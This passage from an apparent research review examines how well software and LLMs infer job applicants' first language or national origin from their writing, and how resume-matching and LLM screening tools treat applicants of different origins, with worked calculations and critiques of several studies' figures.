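Ng and Markov gave GPT-4 essays by highly proficient students with seven first languages. It identified the writer's first language correctly for 95.5% of them, a higher share than for the TOEFL essays. But the students' essays were on average more than twice as long, GPT-4 had fewer languages to choose from, and it may have seen the essays in training. The result shows that a skilled writer's first language can still be detected in a long text, but not that skilled writers are easier to identify.

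Accuracy also depends on the kind of writing. Stehwien and Padó (2015), in *Generalization in Native Language Identification*, trained a support vector machine on TOEFL essays and tested it on other texts by native speakers of seven languages, where random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. It identified the writer's native language for 79.5% of essays from another student collection and 57.7% of posts from Lang-8, a site where native speakers correct learners' writing. Its accuracy on papers from computational linguistics conferences was 49.5%, although the papers were about eleven times as long as the TOEFL essays.

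When Stehwien and Padó trained the program on papers instead, it got 85.7% of them right. But many of the clues about the writers came from the subject matter. Turkish researchers wrote about the structure of words, using terms such as "suffixes", and Spanish ones wrote about machine learning. Deleting the names of countries and languages made almost no difference.

A tool trained on a company's past applications to infer national origin might learn to tell jobs apart instead. If most of the company's Indian applicants wanted software jobs and most of its Polish applicants wanted warehouse jobs, the tool could do well in the company's own tests but mislabel a Polish programmer as Indian.

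### Scientific abstracts before and after AI writing tools

Abstracts of scientific papers resemble a careful cover letter more than exam essays do, because they are short and professionals edit them closely. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano tested whether programs can still classify them. They had no record of the writers' first languages, so they estimated them:

1. They gave an LLM each author's name and asked for the two likeliest countries of origin. They kept the author only if one of the two was also the country of the author's institution.
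2. They kept a paper only if it had at most five authors and the first, second and last shared a country.
3. They converted the country into its main official language.

The labeling method produced eight groups: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A manual check found almost no wrong labels. But the method excludes most people who have moved abroad, such as a researcher with a Chinese name at a German university. Employers in Germany would receive applications from these people, whose English may show the influence of several countries.

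Utami and Sasano fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, on 1,600 abstracts from 1999 to 2021, then tested them on 1,200 other papers. The test set had 50 papers for each of eight languages in each of three periods. The periods divide at 2016, when Google released its neural translation system, and at 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

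| Papers from | Qwen3, fine-tuned | Gemma 3, fine-tuned | Qwen3, given a few examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 or earlier | 72.8% | 71.8% | 37.8% |
| 2016 to 2022 | 65.0% | 62.8% | 18.1% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 63.3% | 59.0% | 14.5% |

Most of the fall in accuracy came before LLMs were in wide use. Fine-tuned Qwen3 lost 7.8 points between the first and second periods and only 1.7 between the second and third, a drop that could easily be chance. Machine translation may have caused the earlier drop, but no one knows which authors used which tools. Research topics also shifted over the years, and Stehwien and Padó's findings suggest that some of the accuracy on older papers may have come from topic.

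The last column matters most for an employer who simply asks a chatbot. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3 did little better than guessing on recent papers. It mostly answered "American English", even though the prompt told it not to take fluency as a sign of a native speaker.

Qwen3's F1 score for Japanese writers fell from 0.76 to 0.46 between the first and last periods, while for Chinese writers it stayed at about 0.87. Utami and Sasano suggest that Chinese researchers may use Chinese AI tools that leave different patterns in the text, but they have no direct evidence. The grammar of the abstracts also became more alike. In the oldest papers, East Asian writers used noticeably fewer articles than Europeans. In the newest, the French, German and Italian writers' use of articles had fallen towards the East Asian level, so a shortage of articles had become a weaker clue to a writer's origin.

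### What each kind of editing removes

In *The Impact of Editorial Intervention on Detecting Native Language Traces*, Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026) edited the same texts in several ways to isolate the effect of editing. Comparing periods can't do this, because the writers and topics change too. The researchers took 450 essays from the Write & Improve collection, 50 for each of nine first languages. They masked names and places, as in the prefix-scoring tests, then had GPT-4o choose each writer's first language from the nine or "Other".

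One essay by a Hindi speaker has a sentence about how people learn English. The table shows two fragments of that sentence after each kind of editing, along with the accuracy over all 450 essays.

| Version | Early in the sentence | Late in the sentence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "searches the way how to learn english" | "now a days most of learners searches online method" | 88.9% |
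| Minimal automatic correction | "searches for the way to learn English" | "nowadays most learners search for an online method" | 84.2% |
| Free correction by GPT-4o mini | "searches for ways to learn English" | "nowadays, most learners look for online methods" | 64.9% |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o mini | "seeks ways to improve their skills" | "nowadays, most turn to online methods" | 28.7% |

Minimal correction fixes only what is wrong, adding the missing "for" and "an" and making the verb agree with "learners". It lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by less than five points. Corrections by human experts had about the same effect (85.1%), so GPT-4o relied mostly on features other than errors.

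The minimal version keeps the phrase "the way to learn English", which is grammatical but slightly odd. Uluslu and colleagues think it may reflect a Hindi sentence pattern. Free correction replaces it with "ways to learn English". The prompt for free correction was only "Improve my English grammar and fix my errors", which is roughly what a job applicant would type. GPT-4o mini went well beyond grammar, and accuracy fell 24 points from its level on the original text.

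Paraphrasing also changes how the writer presents ideas. Elsewhere in the essay, the writer repeatedly opens sentences with "As we know", a habit that fits descriptions of Indian English, and uses the phrase "to live well in this world". Both remained after free correction, and GPT-4o still answered Hindi. The paraphrase removed the second phrase and some of the repetition, and GPT-4o switched to Chinese.

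Editing has the same effect on skilled writers. Utami and Sasano had LLMs rewrite the abstracts they studied using three prompts, from light proofreading to a full polish, and averaged the results. When GPT-4o rewrote abstracts from 2015 or earlier, fine-tuned Qwen3's F1 score on them fell from 0.73 to 0.46. On the newest abstracts it fell from 0.62 to 0.40, so even these still contained traces that editing could remove. Both drops are larger than the difference between the two periods' original scores. Utami and Sasano consider the drops an upper bound for academic writing, since few researchers run every abstract through an LLM.

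Neither team trained a classifier on rewritten text. Fine-tuning has previously recovered signals that prompting missed, for example when Uluslu and Schneider trained a model on essays with the content words removed. A vendor that had thousands of AI-polished letters and knew the writers' first languages might therefore do better than 28.7% by training on them, and a stronger model than GPT-4o might too. It is unclear how much better, because paraphrasing can completely remove some traces of a writer's first language.

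Editing also leaves most content cues in place. A paraphrase is supposed to keep the meaning, so the letter still mentions the university in Chennai, the kind of cue that the masking in these experiments hid. Tan and colleagues found that even a single line listing a language changed how LLMs ranked otherwise identical resumes.

### Who edits, and who gets the wrong label

Ordinary spell-checkers remove few of the signs that a writer is using a second language. For *Employers' Language Proficiency Requirements and Hiring of Immigrants* (2026), Carlsson, Eriksson and Rooth sent 3,154 fictitious applications to real employers in Sweden in 2020 and 2021. A linguist had added typical second-language features to some of the cover letters, choosing ones that common word processors do not flag. About 8% of the applications with the weakest Swedish led to an interview invitation, against 15% of those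 with no such features. In a follow-up survey, 58% of employers said that immigrants commonly send them resumes written in poor Swedish.

At least until recently, many real applications contained plenty of traces of the writer's first language, and applicants had good reason to remove them. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires (2023)* reports that, in an experiment with real jobseekers, writing software improved spelling most for non-native English speakers. In a pool where only some applicants use an LLM, a native language identification tool would mainly identify those who don't, perhaps because they can't afford a good one or think using it would be cheating.

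The other applicants would still get labels, often wrong ones. Uluslu and colleagues expected GPT-4o to choose "Other" as the traces disappeared. It did so more often after paraphrasing, but also frequently answered Spanish, whatever the writer's language. When they repeated the test with Qwen3.6-Plus, a Chinese model, the most common wrong answer was Chinese. They think each model associates generic learner English with the learners most common in its training data. This is a guess, but it would explain why GPT-4o was still right on 48% of the Spanish speakers' paraphrased essays.

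A Turkish applicant who paraphrased a cover letter could be listed as a native Spanish speaker in one employer's database and a native Chinese speaker in another's. If the managers at either employer disliked speakers of the listed language, the applicant would suffer for an origin that isn't theirs.

GPT-4o's confidence fell when the essays were paraphrased, but by less than its accuracy did. Its confidence averaged 92% on the original essays, close to its accuracy of 89%, and 56% on the paraphrases, about twice its accuracy. An employer who used unedited essays to decide how much confidence to require before trusting a label would accept more wrong labels than expected when the text had been paraphrased.

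### When few applicants belong to the group

Low base rates cause as much trouble for a tool that looks for one group as for the detector of second-language writers. If 100 of 2,000 applicants belong to a group, a tool that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,900 will flag 90 people correctly and 95 wrongly, so only 49% of its flags will be right.

The general formula is

share of flags that are right = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·w)

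where b is the base rate, h is the share of the group that the tool finds, and w is the share of other people it wrongly flags. In the example, b is 0.05, h is 0.9 and w is 0.05. Changing one number at a time shows what matters:

| Group's size among 2,000 applicants | Share of group found | Share of others flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
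| 100 | 90% | 5% | 90 | 95 | 49% |
| 20 | 90% | 5% | 18 | 99 | 15% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 19 | 83% |
| 100 | 30% | 5% | 30 | 95 | 24% |

The last row shows roughly what might happen if everyone in the group paraphrased their letters. Reducing wrong flags helps far more than finding the last few members of the group. But benchmark papers usually report overall accuracy, which doesn't show the rate of wrong flags for each language.

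The false positive rate can be high. On the abstracts from 2023 to 2025, fine-tuned Qwen3 recognised 49 of the 50 Korean papers, but it also labelled about 57 of the other 350 papers Korean, or 16%. At those rates, in a pool of 2,000 applicants with 100 Korean speakers, it would correctly flag 98 people and wrongly flag about 310, so only about a quarter of the people it flagged would be Korean speakers.

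An auditor could use a tool's flags to estimate how many applicants belong to a group, even if the flags are unreliable for individuals. In the first example, the tool flagged 185 of 2,000 people. If none of them had belonged to the group, it would have flagged 5% by mistake, or 100 people. Each real member adds 0.85 flags on average, because the tool flags 90% of members instead of 5%. Subtracting 100 from 185 and dividing by 0.85 gives 100, the correct number of members. This works only if someone has measured both rates on similar applications, and no one seems to have done so.

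### Native writers and languages off the list

Most benchmarks include only second-language writers, but most real applicant pools also include many native ones. On the abstracts, which included native writers, fine-tuned Qwen3 mislabelled half of the American papers from 2016 to 2022. It recognised 80% of the American papers from 2023 to 2025, but more than half of the papers it labelled American came from elsewhere. It did worst on British papers, recognising only 28% of them by the last period.

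Models not trained for this task can be biased towards either non-native or native English. When Nicholls and Alperin used small Llama models to classify Reddit users as native or non-native English speakers, the models labelled most of the texts non-native, although half were by people from English-speaking countries. On the polished abstracts, untrained models tended to classify the writing as American English. An employer who tried a chatbot on a few applications would probably not notice either bias.

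Unlisted languages are a separate problem. Even in Ng and Markov's open-set tests, every writer speaks one of the seven or eleven languages in the collection. Removing the list of languages from the prompt cut GPT-4's accuracy on the student essays from 95.5% to 89.1%. A London hospital may receive applications from nurses who speak Malayalam, Tagalog or Yoruba, none of which is among TOEFL11's eleven languages. A classifier trained only on those eleven labels has to assign one of them to each nurse. GPT-4o could answer "Other" in the editing experiment, but every essay there came from a listed language, so the result doesn't show whether it would choose "Other" for an unlisted one.

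Suppose the group in the earlier example is Spanish speakers, and 100 of the remaining 1,900 applicants speak Portuguese, which isn't on the tool's list. If the tool labels 60 of them as Spanish speakers and still wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,800, it makes 150 wrong flags instead of 95. The share of flags that are correct drops from 49% to 38%.

### From first language to national origin

Even when software identifies a writer's first language correctly, it still has to infer the country, and the benchmarks avoid most of this difficulty. Stehwien and Padó took each author's country from their email address and assumed their first language was that country's main language, which they admitted would fail for a country with many foreign researchers, such as the United States. Utami and Sasano kept only countries with one main official language. These choices favour countries like Japan, where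 language and origin nearly always match, and leave out India, Nigeria, Switzerland and Singapore, where they often don't.

Suppose that 100 of the 2,000 applicants have Indian origins. Fifty grew up speaking Hindi or Telugu, the two Indian languages in TOEFL11. The other fifty grew up speaking Tamil, Bengali or English, and some of them were born in the United States to Indian parents. The tool flags 90% of Hindi and Telugu speakers and 5% of everyone else. It flags 45 of the first fifty, two or three of the second, and 95 people who have no Indian origins. The tool misses more than half of the applicants with Indian origins, and only a third of those it flags belong to that group, even though it identifies first languages as accurately as in the first example.

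## Experiments with programs that match resumes to job postings

Many hiring tools rank resumes by how closely they resemble a job posting, without labeling any applicant's origin. A city or school that appears in both the resume and the posting can therefore raise an applicant's rank. Two experiments, in 2020 and 2023, tested this kind of ranking on real resumes from Singapore. Both found large gaps between Chinese, Indian and Malaysian applicants, and both reported that a simple correction mostly closed them. The way the programs work easily explains the gaps, but the correction's success is much more doubtful, because strong preferences in individual postings partly cancelled out in the overall score.

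### Turning a resume into numbers

The simplest matching programs count words. They treat the posting as a search query and each resume as a document, and they turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers with one position for every word in the vocabulary. This discards word order and most traces of grammar.

Raw counts would let very common words dominate, so the program adjusts them with a weighting called tf-idf, short for "term frequency times inverse document frequency". Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a textbook chapter, give the usual formulas:

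tf = 1 + log₁₀(number of times the word occurs in the document), or 0 if it doesn't occur

idf = log₁₀(number of documents / number of documents containing the word)

Suppose 120 of 135 resumes contain "management" and 45 contain "China". The idf is 0.05 for "management" and 0.48 for "China", so one mention of "China" counts about nine times as much as one mention of "management". The formula gives more weight to words that appear in fewer documents, which helps when the word is a rare skill, but it also raises the weight of place names that only some resumes contain.

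To compare a posting p with a resume r, the program calculates the cosine similarity of their vectors:

cos(p, r) = (p · r) / (|p| |r|)

The program multiplies the two vectors position by position, adds up the products, and divides by the length of each vector so that a resume doesn't score higher just for being long. The result is 1 if the two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they share no words. The program ranks the resumes by this score and forwards the top five or ten.

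Word embeddings improve on this by giving each word a much shorter vector, learned from a large body of text. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The Word2Vec vectors trained on Google News, for example, represent "accountant" with 300 numbers. A matching program can add up the vectors of all the words in a resume, do the same for the posting, and take the cosine of the two sums. A resume that says "bookkeeper" can then match a posting that says "accountant".

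### What one city does to the score

Suppose an invented job posting contains only three words: finance, management and Shanghai. One resume contains the same three words, and another contains finance, management and Mumbai. If every word has a weight of 1, the first resume's cosine similarity to the posting is 3/(√3 × √3) = 1.00 and the second's is 2/(√3 × √3) = 0.67. The applicants have the same skills, but the one from Shanghai scores much higher.

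Embeddings make the gap smaller but spread the advantage to more people. Suppose the vectors for Shanghai and Beijing have a cosine of 0.8, those for Shanghai and Mumbai have 0.4, and all other pairs of different words in the example have 0. The Mumbai resume now scores 0.80. A third resume that mentions Beijing scores 0.93, although the posting never mentions it.

A single city name affects the score less in a longer text. If a posting and a resume have 50 equally weighted words each and differ in one, the cosine is 0.98. But the differences between real resumes' scores can also be small. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, found that resumes from the same occupation as a posting scored on average only 0.044 higher than resumes from other occupations. Applicants who studied and worked in one country also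 tend to name it, or its cities, several times.

### Accountants applying for jobs in Singapore

Deshpande, Pan and Foulds (2020), in *Mitigating Demographic Bias in AI-based Resume Filtering*, used 135 resumes from applicants for accounting and finance jobs in Singapore, 45 each from China, India and Malaysia. They took nine postings from a job site, three from each country, and used a tf-idf program to choose the five resumes closest to each posting. Malaysian resumes made up 47% of the selections, Indian ones 42% and Chinese ones 11%. The team reported an overall selection-rate ratio of 0.07, far below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

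The ratio was 0.73 for the Chinese postings but only 0.05 for the Indian and Malaysian ones. When the team plotted the texts on a map that puts similar ones close together, the Chinese resumes were mostly separate from the others, and the postings nearest to them were Chinese. "China", "India" and "Malaysia" were among the most frequent words in the resumes from those countries.

The overall ratio of 0.07 doesn't match the shares. The three groups were the same size, so the ratio should be 11% divided by 47%, or 0.24. The team also reported an overall ratio of 0 for a version that gave Chinese resumes 9% of the places, which is impossible if the shares are right. One share, 43.33%, is possible with 90 places but not with 45, so the figures probably describe the top ten resumes and not the top five. Although the reported figures are inconsistent, the main finding still holds because 0.24 is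 also a very low ratio.

Some of the gap might reflect real differences in fit. Three annotators, with demographic details hidden, judged whether each applicant had the education or experience for each job. They found 90% of the program's choices suitable. Forcing the program to choose equal numbers from each country lowered that figure to 77%, so qualified applicants for a given posting were probably not spread evenly across the three groups. But the annotators ignored language requirements and agreed with each other only moderately, so it's hard to say how much of the gap differences in fit explain.

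### The same test with word embeddings

Li, Li and Lu (2023), in *National Origin Discrimination in Deep-Learning-Powered Automated Resume Screening*, ran a similar test with Word2Vec. They took their resumes from the same public collection as Deshpande and colleagues, so the two experiments aren't independent. They kept 105 resumes, of which 48 were from China, 28 from India and 29 from Malaysia. They again used nine postings, three per country, and chose the top ten resumes for each.

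The overall ratio was 0.309, with 0.330 for the Malaysian postings, 0.292 for the Chinese ones and 0.165 for the Indian ones. About 62% of the chosen resumes suited the job, compared with 39% of all resume-posting pairs, so the program did better than random selection but favoured some groups. With GloVe, another set of embeddings, the overall ratio was 0.428 and only half of the chosen resumes suited the job.

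Ratios like these depend heavily on the length of the shortlist. As Li and colleagues point out, a very short list can easily leave one group with no places, which makes the ratio 0, while a list that includes most of the pool pushes the ratio towards 1. The values 0.309 and 0.07 therefore can't show whether embeddings are fairer than tf-idf.

### The p-ratio correction

Both teams tried to correct the scores by reducing the weight of words that one group uses much more than another. They measured this with a p-ratio for each word t:

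p(t) = P(t | the group that uses t least) / P(t | the group that uses t most)

Deshpande and colleagues defined P as the share of a group's resumes that contain a given word, while Li and colleagues used the word's average frequency in the group. The p-ratio is 1 for a word that all groups use equally and 0 for a word that one group never uses. The basic version of the correction multiplies each word's weight by its p-ratio.

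The plain version also punishes ordinary job vocabulary. In Li and colleagues' data, "audit" has a p-ratio of 0.574, so it would lose 43% of its weight in a search for accountants. Both teams therefore passed the p-ratio through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that works almost like a switch:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−λ(p(t) − τ)))

Here τ is the threshold and λ is the slope, which sets how sharply the weight changes near the threshold. Li and colleagues chose a slope of 50 and a threshold of 0.4. Deshpande and colleagues used the same slope with a threshold of 0.6 for their main fairness test. The table applies both thresholds to the p-ratios Li and colleagues reported.

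| Word | p-ratio | Weight at threshold 0.4 | Weight at threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| management | 0.966 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| finance | 0.900 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| audit | 0.574 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| shanghai | 0.144 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| india | 0.065 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The threshold determines whether "audit" is treated as a skill or as a sign of origin. The formula only measures how unevenly the groups use a word, so it can't separate skills from signs of origin.

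In the three-word example, a threshold of 0.4 removes the city from both resumes if "Mumbai" has a p-ratio as low as that of "india". Li and colleagues adjusted only the resumes, so the posting still contains "Shanghai", and both applicants score 2/(√2 × √3) = 0.82. Deshpande and colleagues adjusted the postings too, which would give both applicants a score of 1.00. Applying the plain p-ratio to the resumes would leave the Shanghai applicant ahead by about 0.06, down from 0.33.

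### What the correction achieved

This is how the correction changed the results of Deshpande and colleagues. The recalculated ratio is the lowest share divided by the highest.

| Method | Chinese, Indian and Malaysian shares | Recalculated ratio | Reported overall ratio | Suitable choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tf-idf | 11%, 42%, 47% | 0.24 | 0.07 | 90% |
| With plain p-ratio | 26%, 33%, 41% | 0.62 | 0.37 | 73% |
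| With sigmoid | 27%, 31%, 42% | 0.63 | 0.92 | 87% |
| Equal numbers from each country | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 77% |

The reported ratios make the sigmoid look much fairer than the plain p-ratio, but the shares are almost the same, and the recalculated ratio is below 0.8 for both. The sigmoid's two best figures also come from different thresholds, 0.6 for the 0.92 and 0.32 for the 87%. The correction clearly helped Chinese applicants, but the team didn't report how suitable the choices were at 0.6, where a word like "audit" might lose most of its weight, so any loss of accuracy there is unknown.

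Deshpande and colleagues point out that forcing equal numbers from each country requires knowing the origin of every new applicant, which employers often can't ask about. The p-ratio needs origin labels only for the resumes it learns from.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, both versions of the correction raised the overall ratio from 0.309 to 0.782. The sigmoid version also raised the share of suitable choices from 62% to 69%, or six more out of 90.

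### How opposite preferences cancel

The sigmoid improved the ratios for individual countries' postings unevenly. The ratio for Malaysian postings rose from 0.330 to 0.802, just above the four-fifths threshold. The ratio for Chinese postings rose from 0.292 to 0.637, and the ratio for Indian postings only from 0.165 to 0.189. Deshpande and colleagues reported an overall ratio of 0.923 after the correction, but ratios between 0.46 and 0.50 for each country's postings.

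An overall ratio can be higher than each of the ratios it combines because opposite preferences cancel out. Suppose a Chinese and an Indian employer each choose ten people from a pool with equal numbers of Chinese and Indian applicants. The Chinese employer picks eight Chinese and two Indian applicants, and the Indian employer does the reverse. Each employer's ratio is 0.25, but each group gets ten places in total, so the overall ratio is 1.

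Li and colleagues did not publish how many places each group got. They did publish the share of suitable choices for each combination of posting and resume origin, and after the sigmoid correction those shares fit only one division of the places:

| Postings from | Places for 48 Chinese resumes | Places for 28 Indian resumes | Places for 29 Malaysian resumes | Ratio from these places | Reported ratio |
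|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 15 | 8 | 7 | 0.77 | 0.637 |
| India | 6 | 5 | 19 | 0.19 | 0.189 |
| Malaysia | 13 | 9 | 8 | 0.84 | 0.802 |
| All three | 34 | 22 | 34 | 0.60 | 0.782 |

The ratios in the table adjust for group size. They don't all match the ones Li and colleagues reported, perhaps because the paper counted a resume only once even if it was selected for several postings. By this count the overall ratio after the correction is 0.60, so the system still fails the four-fifths test.

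Malaysian resumes took 19 of the 30 places for the Indian postings, so a Chinese applicant had about a fifth of a Malaysian applicant's chance. Malaysian resumes took only 15 of the 60 places for the Chinese and Malaysian postings, which hid much of the imbalance in the total. The matches for the Indian postings didn't favor Indian applicants, and merit doesn't explain the preference for Malaysian ones. All five of the Indian resumes chosen suited the job, but only ten of the 19 Malaysian ones did. The correction had already removed the words that differed most between the groups, so something else in the texts caused this preference, but the experiment can't show what.

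An overall ratio would matter if one employer had written all nine postings and hired for them together. But these postings came from different countries, and an applicant usually competes for one job at a time. If a program ranks a Chinese accountant low for the Indian postings, it does not help her that the program ranks Malaysians low for other postings.

### Tiny samples and circular labels

With three postings per country, one unusual posting can greatly change a country's ratio, and neither team tested how much of the difference was due to chance. Both teams also tested the word weights on the same resumes they had learned them from. "Shanghai" gets a low weight because the program already has data on which applicants mention it. If a new applicant mentions Chengdu and none of the original resumes did, the program would have no p-ratio for it.

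Small groups also produce false alarms, because many useful skills will be missing by chance from a group of 28 or 29 people. If two Chinese applicants mention an unusual accounting package and no Indian or Malaysian applicant does, the package's p-ratio is 0 and the program ignores it.

The teams' method of labelling origin makes the effect look stronger. Deshpande and colleagues worked out each applicant's origin from their schooling and first jobs, and kept only resumes where it was clear. The education and work sections are where place names appear, so the groups were bound to differ in the words the matching program responds to. A Chinese applicant who had studied and worked only in Singapore would probably have been left out or counted in the wrong group. The experiments therefore measure what happens to people whose resumes show a foreign education or career. Some employers might have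 a legitimate interest in that experience, which is one reason a raw gap between groups doesn't prove discrimination.

Li and colleagues also claim their experiments showed that software can recognise a person's national origin "to a certain extent" from their writing. As evidence they show word clouds for each group and a plot in which the resumes cluster by country. They don't report how often a classifier gets the origin right. The closest figure they give comes from a manual check of their automatic country labels, after which they kept 105 of 129 resumes (81%). They don't explain how the automatic labelling worked or why they dropped each of the other 24.

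Even if the claim is true, it provides little evidence about linguistic traces. Before matching, Li and colleagues removed very common words such as "the" and cut the remaining words down to their stems, which would hide most missing articles and wrong endings. The clusters also became less distinct when the correction reduced the weight of words that one group used more than the others. This is consistent with the groups differing in content cues, such as the names of cities and schools, although preferences in ordinary vocabulary could contribute too.

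### Matching by similarity now that LLMs screen resumes

Employers can now ask an LLM to judge applicants directly, but similarity scores often determine which resumes it receives. *ConFit v3* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. An embedding model, which turns a whole text into one vector, ranks all the resumes for a posting, and an LLM then reorders only the top 20. The embedding model goes first because it can rank tens of thousands of resumes with little compute. Even if the LLM treats those 20 resumes fairly, it never receives the resume of an applicant whom the embedding model ranked 21st because of a city on their resume.

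Newer embedding models read words in context, so the exact ratios from Singapore are a poor guide to how they behave. They can still be sensitive to details unrelated to the job. Wilson and Caliskan tested three models built on Mistral-7B, an open-weight LLM, with 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions. They added names typical of Black or White Americans to otherwise identical resumes, and the White names did significantly better in 85.1% of the tests. Shortening the resumes, which made the name a bigger part of the text, increased the number of biased results by 22.2%. A place name might have a similar effect, but Wilson and Caliskan tested only race and gender.

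Seshadri and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best*, studied a pipeline in which an embedding model retrieves resumes and an LLM summarises them. Most of the bias came from the retrieval step. When they changed the name on a top-five resume to one typical of another race or gender, the resume fell out of the top five nearly half the time. But swapping a few letters to imitate typos, or replacing line breaks with spaces, sometimes had about as much effect. A change in rank after editing a sign of origin is therefore weak evidence of bias unless researchers compare it with the effect of harmless edits of a similar size.

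The best recent result for origin-related details comes from the staffing company ManpowerGroup. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) call embeddings with cosine similarity the core of modern matching systems. In their version, an LLM first rewrites each resume into fixed fields such as role, skills and education. They list no field for address or languages, so the rewriting may remove some signs of origin, though a university's name could remain. They used LLMs to write 100 basic resumes and nine altered versions of each, combining details such as a distant home, knowledge of Arabic or a North African name. The ratio was between 0.84 and 0.92 for every version.

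That ratio can't detect the kind of gap that appeared in Singapore, because Yashwant and colleagues ranked each altered resume only against others with the same alterations. If speaking Arabic lowered everyone's score by the same amount, the order would not change and the ratio would show no problem. They also compared the scores directly, and the average shifts were all below 0.01. This is more reassuring, but they present the exercise as a worked example, not as evidence about any product in use. Testing for a penalty on origin requires ranking applicants of different origins together, one posting at a time.

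## Experiments with language models that judge applicants

Paired tests can show whether a sign of origin puts an applicant at a disadvantage when an LLM judges the application. In these experiments, LLMs usually infer an applicant's background from a few lines of a resume. Many then treat otherwise equal applicants differently, mostly by a few percentage points. The direction of the gap depends on the model, the country and the kind of sign.

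### What a paired test can show

If two applications are identical except for one detail, a consistent difference in how a judge treats them must come from that detail. Hiring records alone can't isolate the effect of national origin, because applicants from two countries usually also differ in their schools, jobs and experience. Comparing matched applications works well with LLMs because a researcher can start each request afresh, whereas a human recruiter might notice the same resume arriving twice.

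Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, built 24,024 pairs of fictional applicants for real US job postings. The applicants in a pair differed only in their names, one typical of Black Americans and the other of White Americans. The team asked each LLM whether to call the applicant for a phone interview. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 pairs. It said yes only to the White name in 953 pairs and only to the Black name in 443, so the gap in favour of White names was

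(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

To check whether chance could explain the imbalance, they used McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs with matching answers. With b and c for the two counts, it calculates

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only about once in 20 tests, so it is a very unlikely explanation here.

A single changed decision is much weaker evidence, because LLM decisions also change for trivial reasons. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 applicants for 17 occupations and presented each one's qualifications in five ways. One version was wordier, and another had the jumbled layout that file conversion can leave. Six small open-weight LLMs scored every version. Changing the presentation changed the outcome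 of between 28.5% and 45.6% of the comparisons between two applicants.

Those figures overstate the problem a little, because they count a move from a tie to a narrow preference as a change, and because a fifth of the comparisons were between applicants Chen and Xiao designed to be equally good. But even Llama 3.1 8B, which put the stronger applicant ahead 78% of the time, changed 29.6% of its decisions. The team didn't test signs of origin, but their result means that showing bias requires many pairs, with the changes going one way more often than the other.

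When a paired test changes several things at once, it also can't show which of them mattered. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 resumes, which differed in names, pronouns and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. All five LLMs they tested estimated higher salaries for the male versions, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The team then varied the names and pronouns separately from the descriptive words on 300 resumes. Where the names and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for between a third and three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words for the rest. An experiment that adds a language, a club and a hobby at the same time likewise can't separate their effects.

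### Four thousand resumes in Singapore

The Singapore experiment by Tan and colleagues covers several kinds of origin cue at once. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a neutral resume for each of 100 job postings from 20 occupations. The team asked the model to include small weaknesses, such as slightly too little experience, because an added detail could not raise a score that was already 100. They then filled in the four optional fields, from languages to hobbies, with details typical of Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian men or women. This gave 40 versions of each resume, or 4,000 in all.

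They had 18 LLMs judge the resumes in two ways. In the head-to-head test, an LLM compared each version with the neutral resume for the same job, which left out the section on languages and interests. The LLM could pick either resume or declare a tie, and the team ran every comparison in both orders. With ties counted as half a win, a model that ignored the added details would give every group a 50% win rate.

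In the scoring test, the LLM scored each resume separately from 1 to 100. The team recorded how often each group got the highest score for a job. If the added details had no effect, all 41 resumes would get the same score, so every group would get the highest score for every job.

### Recovering ethnicity from what remains

When asked to name the applicant's ethnicity, LLMs had F1 scores from 0.925 to 0.997. For gender, their scores ranged from 0.911 to 0.980. Thirty-two human reviewers in Singapore did as well as the models once they had seen all the details.

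The finding that listed languages alone reveal ethnicity comes from a test that removed the details in stages. Gemini 3 Flash, a newer Google model, scored 0.972 with all the details present and about the same with only the languages left. Removing the languages too left all four fields empty, and the score fell to 0.130. This drop therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the languages, and the test can't show whether the other fields would also have been enough.

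In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether LLMs can infer an applicant's background from a resume. They wrote 620 resumes for professional jobs in Sydney, all listing English as the only language. Signs of an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background appeared only in sentences about community work, activities and interests. Nine open-weight LLMs could name one of the groups or answer that they couldn't tell. They identified the intended background 75.7% of the time, and always did so when the signs were explicit. When the signs were subtle, the best model identified it 69.0% of the time and the worst 8.6%.

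An employer can therefore hide some applicants' backgrounds from some models by deleting the languages line, but this probably won't work for an applicant who mentions coaching at a Vietnamese community centre.

### How large the gaps were

Chinese markers won most often in the head-to-head test for every type of job. This table gives the win rates, averaged over the 18 models, when Tan and colleagues asked only for a verdict. The last row is the average of the other rows, weighted by the number of jobs.

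| Jobs | Chinese | Caucasian | Malay | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in male-dominated occupations | 59.2% | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| 25 in female-dominated occupations | 63.8% | 61.2% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
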